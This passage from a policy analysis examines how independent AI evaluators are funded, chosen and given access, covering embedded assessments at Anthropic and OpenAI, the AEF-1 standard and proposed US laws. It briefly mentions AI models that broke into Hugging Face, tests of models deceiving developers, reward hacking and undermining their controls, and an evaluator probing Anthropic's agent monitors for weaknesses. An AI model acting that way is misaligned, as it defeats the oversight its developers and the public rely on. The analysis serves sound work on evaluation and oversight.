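The institute has produced at least one important result that its industrial sponsors had little reason to want. In 2000, a team it commissioned reanalysed the data from two studies that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. Industry groups had disputed the studies, but the reanalysis largely confirmed their findings. This is a single case, however, and nobody has compared the institute's conclusions with those of a similar body that is funded differently.

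Meta funds the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep users' posts. Meta pays through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take back what it has given. The trust initially received $130 million over six years. A company owned by the trust employs the board's members. No one can end a member's contract without the agreement of trustees who serve fixed terms.

These rules protect individual members well, but the board as a whole depends on Meta periodically adding money to the trust. During a funded period, the board would pass Adan and colleagues' test because Meta can't withdraw the money at will. As that period nears its end, the board's position looks more like that of an evaluator waiting for more compute credits. The board has often overruled Meta, which is encouraging, but it picks difficult cases, and nobody knows whether it would have overruled Meta more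 often with secure funding.

All three institutions control how companies' money reaches an assessor, but none of their funding arrangements gives the assessor access to the information it needs. The PCAOB, for example, can demand an accounting firm's records because the law gives it that power.

### Recusal and rotation

There is little evidence on whether recusal changes decisions. At the FDA committee meetings that Lurie and colleagues studied, too few members recused themselves to show much about its effect. The researchers recounted the votes without the members who had conflicts and found that no result would have been reversed. But a recount can't show how the discussion might have gone without those members, or who might have replaced them.

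An institution should probably still use recusal, because it is easy when others can do the work and it removes at least one biased vote. Recusal is most convincing when members with conflicts don't decide for themselves whether to recuse.

Rotation, which limits how long the same assessor can work with one company, has a better case in theory. In the bribery games by Abbink and colleagues, rotating staff significantly reduced bribery. But Gujarat's old audit system required rotation, and false reports were still common. Plants chose each new auditor themselves, so an audit firm that wanted more work in the industry had a reason to be known as lenient. Rotation seems unlikely to help much unless someone other than the company picks the replacement.

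Rotation can also make audits worse, because a new auditor must learn how a company works and may miss things that an experienced one would notice. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning assessors for longer than a year in complicated fields such as financial auditing. Three former SEC chairs called for compulsory rotation when Congress reformed American auditing in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it. For AI, a public evaluator could rotate its staff between developers more easily than a government could rotate whole institutes. Rotating staff would weaken personal loyalties, but not the institute's dependence on developers.

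### Cooling-off periods and share bans

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a cooling-off period for people who move between AI companies and their auditors, in either direction, and standard terms that stop AI companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Both proposals are based on practice in other industries, and the case for a cooling-off period doesn't rest on a test of whether waiting periods make auditors more accurate.

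A scandal at the PCAOB suggests what a waiting period can and can't prevent. In 2015 one of its employees joined the accounting firm KPMG and took a confidential list of the KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. Another employee, still at the board and hoping for a job at KPMG, later leaked more lists. In 2019 the SEC fined KPMG $50 million, partly for using the lists. A one-year waiting period would have made the first employee's list useless, but it would not have stopped the second employee, who was trying to please a prospective employer, much as the patent examiners did.

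Compulsory fees prevented KPMG's clients from cutting the board's funding, but they didn't stop the firm from getting what it wanted through a few people who hoped to advance their careers.

Nobody knows whether banning evaluators from owning shares in AI companies makes their assessments more accurate. The ban's effect would be hard to isolate because institutions that have one usually have other strict rules too.

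The timing of a ban on owning shares matters. In 2014 the researchers Rajgopal and White reported that SEC employees had sold shares at suspiciously good moments, including before the agency announced action against the companies. The SEC replied that its ethics rules had required most of these sales, because staff had to sell their shares before working on a case. The rule was meant to remove conflicts of interest, but it may have let some employees avoid losses.

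A public AI evaluator has a further reason to make recruits sell their shares before they start work, rather than when it assigns them to test a particular company's model. An order to sell at that point could reveal that the evaluator was about to investigate the company, and staff who sold early would benefit if the investigation went badly for the company.

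## What do rules and proposals for AI evaluators require, and what do they miss?

Public evaluators increasingly rely on private ones. The non-profit METR, for example, helps the EU AI Office with its technical methods under a contract. METR also lists the UK institute among its donors. The institute planned to have METR review the July 2026 incident in the institute's own cybersecurity tests, which would mean METR judging one of its donors.

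New rules add to this reliance. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires the companies that sign it to have qualified outsiders evaluate those models (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). Several American states have begun to approve private evaluators or to make developers hire them. Lawmakers often call these evaluators independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are licensed groups of experts that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. If a government accepts an IVO's findings instead of running its own tests, it also accepts any bias in them, even if its own staff have no ties to industry.

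Most private evaluators work on terms that developers set. Kalkar and colleagues observe that the leading companies largely control what outsiders assess, who does the assessing, who pays and what the public sees. Some companies also give evaluators very little time.

### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR and Transluce, has written a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. It comes with a checklist that evaluators can publish alongside their findings.

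The main condition on ownership and payment is that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". This rules out control, but not all payment. A developer that supplied nearly all of an evaluator's income would surely control it financially, while one that paid for a single small project probably would not. In cases between these, the evaluator filling in the checklist has to judge its own independence.

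The checklist covers whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or its direct competitors. It also requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator.

### Job offers and other gaps

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) is the best-developed criticism of AEF-1. Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the study of industry ties in social media research, starts with the Forum's members. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the charity had a name like "Carboniferous Giving".

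METR's list of supporters is some evidence for this argument. METR refuses money from AI companies and donations that their employees make or direct. But it has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, the early Anthropic investor who also supports LawZero. A rule that covers a company's employees but not its investors leaves out some of the people with the most to gain.

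Bak-Coleman's map shows how common these connections are, but it doesn't show whether they have changed any findings. Many of the donors have also funded research on the dangers of AI for years, so an evaluator hoping to please them might be too harsh on a model rather than too lenient. His stronger point is about public trust. He quotes METR's conflict-of-interest policy, under which the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew everything about a conflict would "have materially less trust in the assessment". An outsider could lose that trust without believing that anyone had acted dishonestly.

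People involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1, and he published a critique of it on 3 December. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects most strongly to the word "simultaneously" in the question about employment. An evaluator who left the developer last month can truthfully answer no, as can one who has just finished consulting for it or has a job offer from it. Scientific journals usually ask about recent years as well. PNAS, for example, covers the 48 months before submission.

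His main example is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published two weeks before the company's shares began trading. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist accurately recorded "No" for simultaneous employment because the evaluator did not yet work there.

METR disclosed these job talks itself, and Bak-Coleman cites its disclosures as his source. Answering the employment question would not have revealed this conflict, though AEF-1's general requirement to disclose potential conflicts arguably covers it. A more secretive evaluator could still answer every specific question honestly without mentioning such talks.

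The job talks were disclosed, but the evaluator stayed on the project. US ethics law would normally have required a federal official in the same position to step aside. There is no evidence that the talks softened METR's assessment, but METR could have removed the doubt by replacing the evaluator, if someone else there had the right skills.

Bak-Coleman gives two examples of past ties. One researcher had consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and is listed as a contributor to the company's safety document for GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model. Another left OpenAI for METR and was credited in a METR report that assessed OpenAI, but the report's checklist did not include his recent job. Both men know a lot about the models, which is presumably why the evaluators wanted them. Asking about recent jobs would have told readers where they had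 worked without excluding either of them.

AEF-1's condition on control applies only to the developer under assessment, not to its competitors, so OpenAI could in principle control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic. The evaluator would have to disclose OpenAI's stake but could still do the assessment. By contrast, when the American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology write guidelines, they count a tie to a company with a competing product as relevant. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.

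This gap already matters in the case of Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose it as an assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds its shares, it part-owns a firm with privileged access to its main rival. A small investor may have no say in what Goodfire does, and nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls it. But OpenAI and readers of Goodfire's publications have an obvious interest in knowing about the stake.

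Bak-Coleman also says that the checklist would miss an evaluator who gave his shares to his sister, or one who feared that a harsh report would mean no invitation to the next evaluation. The Forum could fix the problem with shares by asking about more relatives. Adding a question about the fear of losing access wouldn't help, because nearly every evaluator of unreleased models would have to answer yes. Fixing that problem would require changing who decides whether evaluators are invited back.

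### From outside testers to embedded evaluators

Most private evaluators have tested models from outside, by sending them queries over the internet. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can see how it trains, monitors and uses its models. For example, an outside evaluator can find out whether a model sometimes tries to deceive people, but only someone with access to the company's records can check whether the model has deceived the company's engineers.

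METR did the first embedded assessment in March 2026. As Charnock and colleagues describe, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. In July and August, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face. The evaluators could not query the model involved or directly view some of the relevant data.

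In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators permanently, and Sam Altman promised independent evaluators access similar to that of an OpenAI employee. In September or October, several developers also signed a White House accord in which they pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Charnock and colleagues' recommendations are a useful standard for judging the agreements that followed. Assessments would run continuously, evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and a detailed public report would come out at least every quarter. The developer could remove narrowly defined sensitive information from the report, but not findings it disliked. Evaluators would take serious unresolved problems to the company's board or, in the worst cases, to a government body.

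### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

Six METR employees began work at Anthropic in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the six have "employee-like access" and that METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic provides their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free model time from them. By Adan and colleagues' test, METR controls its money but not its access or much of its computing.

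*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but Anthropic can remove the evidence behind them. Within three weeks, this power affected METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This is probably the report that Liam Byrne described to the Prime Minister.

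Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable in a report about how to speed up AI research, because the most informative evidence may also be the most useful to a rival. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

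Readers therefore knew that something was missing and roughly what it concerned, but they still had to trust METR's interpretation of it. That required considerable trust, because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's conclusion, as the engineering colleges rechecked the auditors' readings in Gujarat.

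Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is further from the usual idea of independence. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company says it expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Spread evenly, Anthropic's share would be $200 million a year, about two and a half times the UK institute's budget and twenty times the US centre's. Some of this may go to tools and training rather than Accenture's fees, but a private arrangement on this scale could easily outgrow the public bodies.

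Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic funds Accenture's evaluation work directly, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better but doesn't exist yet. Accenture also runs the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but it builds its clients' software with Claude and so has reasons to want Claude to look safe. Its evaluation staff will be working for a client that is also an important supplier.

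Anthropic was open about the problem and could hardly have set up a national funding system by itself. It also works with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, and was talking to others, including Hugging Face. Having several evaluators helps if their work overlaps enough for them to contradict one another, but if each covers a different subject, the public gets only one opinion per subject.

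### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their agreements differ, and Transluce has published the most complete terms.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce staff will review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. They can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning.

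Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each embedded employee and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Screening makes sense for people who will see trade secrets, but it also gives OpenAI a say in who assesses it, and the company might reject a critic with an awkward reputation.

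Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives or to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The two sides intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will be negotiating the terms of that assessment while it writes its report on the pilot.

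OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information from the report. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived its developers far more often than the public version does, the Safety and Security Committee would receive the full finding, but the public would not. Transluce could say that restrictions had affected its conclusions, which might alert careful readers but wouldn't tell them what was wrong.

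Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. It will publish two reports. Apollo's terms, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), allow OpenAI to ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

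Another rule lets Apollo publish what an OpenAI employee tells it, such as that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also makes the most useful conversations, about things nobody wrote down, the hardest to report. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

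METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. OpenAI chose the run, and METR sets its own priorities within it. Goodfire's work looks more like consulting because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. That suggests Goodfire values its independence, but also that a company might want to buy its assessor. AEF-1's question about employment would not cover that possibility either.

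Many safety researchers said the programme fell far short of what Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce supports them on the main point, saying its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise, but he thinks it picked credible partners for valuable work that nobody had forced it to allow.

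The terms are better than those of earlier evaluations. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as an outside evaluator in June, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report for publication, which on its face gave the company a veto. By November, OpenAI's assessors could at least explain their working conditions and tell readers when redactions mattered.

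Some delay before publication is also reasonable. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published in September, include time to fix problems before the public hears of them. A fixed limit, such as 90 days, would stop a company from using an unfinished fix to hold back a report indefinitely.

All these arrangements depend on the host company's willingness to continue. Anthropic has promised a permanent programme, which is a stronger commitment than OpenAI's temporary pilots, but the promise is voluntary and Anthropic could withdraw it. METR's access at Anthropic is better than the UK institute's was before September 2026, but it is no more secure.

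### What the American laws require

The table compares four American measures that take different approaches to private evaluation. It relies mainly on Kalkar and colleagues' November 2026 review of the legislation.

| Measure | Status | What it requires or creates | Who approves or picks the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted in September 2026 | State recognition for IVOs by 2028, with no duty on developers to use one | The state approves IVOs |
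| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed in May 2026 | A pilot programme that assesses AI systems against risk standards set by the state | The state can select up to five IVOs |
| Illinois SB 315 | Became law in July 2026 | A yearly independent audit of large frontier developers from 2028 | The developer hires a qualified auditor |
| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in July 2026, not law | An assessment of large frontier developers every six months | The Commerce Department would license IVOs |

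To be approved by California as an independent verification organisation (IVO), an organisation must show its expertise, independence and methods to the state's Government Operations Agency. But developers don't have to hire an IVO, so a company that dislikes the approved evaluators can use a different one or none at all. The law could still be useful if insurers, large customers or other states start asking for an approved evaluator. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

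Illinois has the opposite weakness. Its law makes the audit compulsory, but the developer must "annually retain a third party" to carry it out, so the developer is the auditor's client, as plants were under Gujarat's old system.

The Illinois audit also has a narrower purpose than a test for dangerous abilities. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, which include publishing a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. A developer could follow a weak framework and still release a dangerous model.

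Connecticut is the only one of the four where the state selects the evaluators for a programme. It therefore comes closest to independent assignment, though on a small scale. With at most five evaluators, the state could compare their work on similar systems and learn which were lenient. It would learn more from the pilot if it assigned some systems to two evaluators at once.

The FRONTIER AI Act would combine a duty on developers with a federal licence for evaluators. Licensing would keep out the least competent evaluators, but developers could still pick the most lenient of those that qualify, as banks did with credit rating agencies, unless the Commerce Department also assigned evaluators or checked their work closely.

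Federal licensing would also give politicians more influence. An earlier discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, proposed that the US centre license most evaluators. An administration that had already removed the centre's director could also pressure private evaluators by delaying their licences or threatening to withdraw them. A licensing body would need published criteria and a right of appeal to make such pressure difficult.

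Any law that requires assessments at fixed intervals can leave new models unassessed. Anthropic released two major models within three weeks in September 2026, so several launches could fall between assessments even if they took place every six months. Kalkar and colleagues argue that an IVO's finding should apply only to the version and use it examined, and that a new version needs a fresh review. The public can learn from a yearly audit how well a company manages risk, but not whether its latest model is safe.

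Other states are more cautious. Virginia has ordered a study of whether IVOs would work, and an Ohio bill introduced in December 2025 would create a voluntary licence. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey by Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs, in which 67% of Americans had a positive impression of them. Most respondents had probably just heard of IVOs for the first time, so the result is weak evidence of which design they would prefer.

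### A pooled fund with a separate administrator

Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to be financially independent of the companies they assess, without taxpayers bearing the cost. They propose that companies pay into a common fund run by a separate administrator, which would divide the money between evaluations, select qualified IVOs and pay them.

Suppose five developers each pay the administrator $20 million a year, and the administrator assigns an IVO to assess one developer's new model. If the IVO finds a serious flaw, the developer can't refuse to pay it or drop it next year, because the administrator makes both decisions. The IVO has more reason to worry about its reputation with the administrator, which should want accurate work.

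If the payments are voluntary, the angry company can leave and take a fifth of the fund with it. If companies pay in proportion to their revenue, the largest might supply half of the money. The pressure would then fall on the administrator instead of the IVO, and the administrator might quietly stop assigning evaluators who upset the biggest contributor. A law that made the payments compulsory would prevent this, as one does for the PCAOB's fees.

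Each part of the administrator's job could also allow influence to return. If companies had seats on its board, they could help choose the IVOs that evaluate them. If the administrator paid IVOs per report, they would earn more by working quickly. Repeat checks like those in Gujarat would make hasty work riskier.

The proposal is sensible, but some of the people who wrote it work for the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and Humane Intelligence, which are part of the field that such a fund would support. This interest is a reason to examine the details carefully rather than dismiss the idea. Anthropic, which would be one of the companies paying, also says that pooled funding would be better than the present system.

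### A clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation in Washington, has proposed a clearinghouse that would match AI developers with evaluators, so that developers don't choose their own. It could be combined with a pooled fund to pay evaluators, because a clearinghouse alone could leave the company paying its assigned evaluator directly, and a fund alone could still let the company pick a favourite.

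A clearinghouse would also be well placed to address the gaps that Bak-Coleman found. It could keep a confidential register of evaluators' recent jobs, job negotiations, shareholdings and investors, and check it before each assignment. It could then assign anyone discussing a job with a developer to evaluate a different company.

There may not be enough evaluators to make this work yet. Anthropic and OpenAI have together named six partners for this kind of work: METR, SecureBio, Accenture, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. For an assessment of Anthropic, a strict clearinghouse would rule out Accenture, which Anthropic pays, and probably Goodfire, in which it has invested. That leaves four, one of which, SecureBio, specialises in biology. Drawing from the other three is better than letting the company choose, but Gujarat's lottery had far more firms to draw from.

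There are few evaluators partly because people are reluctant to start a firm that can get work only by persuading developers to let it in. Guaranteed funding and regular assignments would probably attract more evaluators, including some from universities and accounting firms. In the meantime, a clearinghouse could form mixed teams with staff borrowed from several evaluators, which would also make it harder for one organisation's personal ties or funding to determine the result.

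Neither proposal would give evaluators access unless developers had to accept whichever evaluator they were given. A developer that volunteered for a clearinghouse could leave when it was assigned a strict evaluator, and companies based abroad could ignore the clearinghouse altogether. Combining a legal duty like the one in Illinois with assignment by someone other than the developer would address more of the problem than either measure alone.

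### Five tests of independence

The table compares three of the private arrangements with the UK institute and with a pooled fund whose administrator also assigns the evaluators. A written rule can settle who pays or which jobs an evaluator may hold. Access is harder to settle by rule, because the developer can still refuse it in every working arrangement here.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who pays? | Who can withdraw access? | Who controls publication? | Which staff ties are barred? |
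|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors, with equipment, workspace and free model time from Anthropic | Anthropic | METR writes the conclusions, and Anthropic can redact non-public evidence | Shares in Anthropic, under Anthropic's criteria, while METR disclosed one evaluator's job talks |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with investment from Accenture | Anthropic | No common standard for reporting yet | Shares in Anthropic, under Anthropic's criteria |
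| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each employee | No fee, and OpenAI covers computing | OpenAI, which also decides on requests for more | Transluce, with redactions and no results on internal-only models | OpenAI screens staff for conflicts |
| UK institute | The government, but the developer must agree to each test of an unreleased model | Mainly taxpayers | The developer, sometimes at its own government's request | The institute, as part of the government | Shares that conflict with the work, if the department orders a sale, and some later jobs for up to two years |
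| Pooled fund with assignment | The administrator | Developers, through the fund | The developer, unless a law compels access | Depends on the law or contract | Whatever the administrator prohibits |
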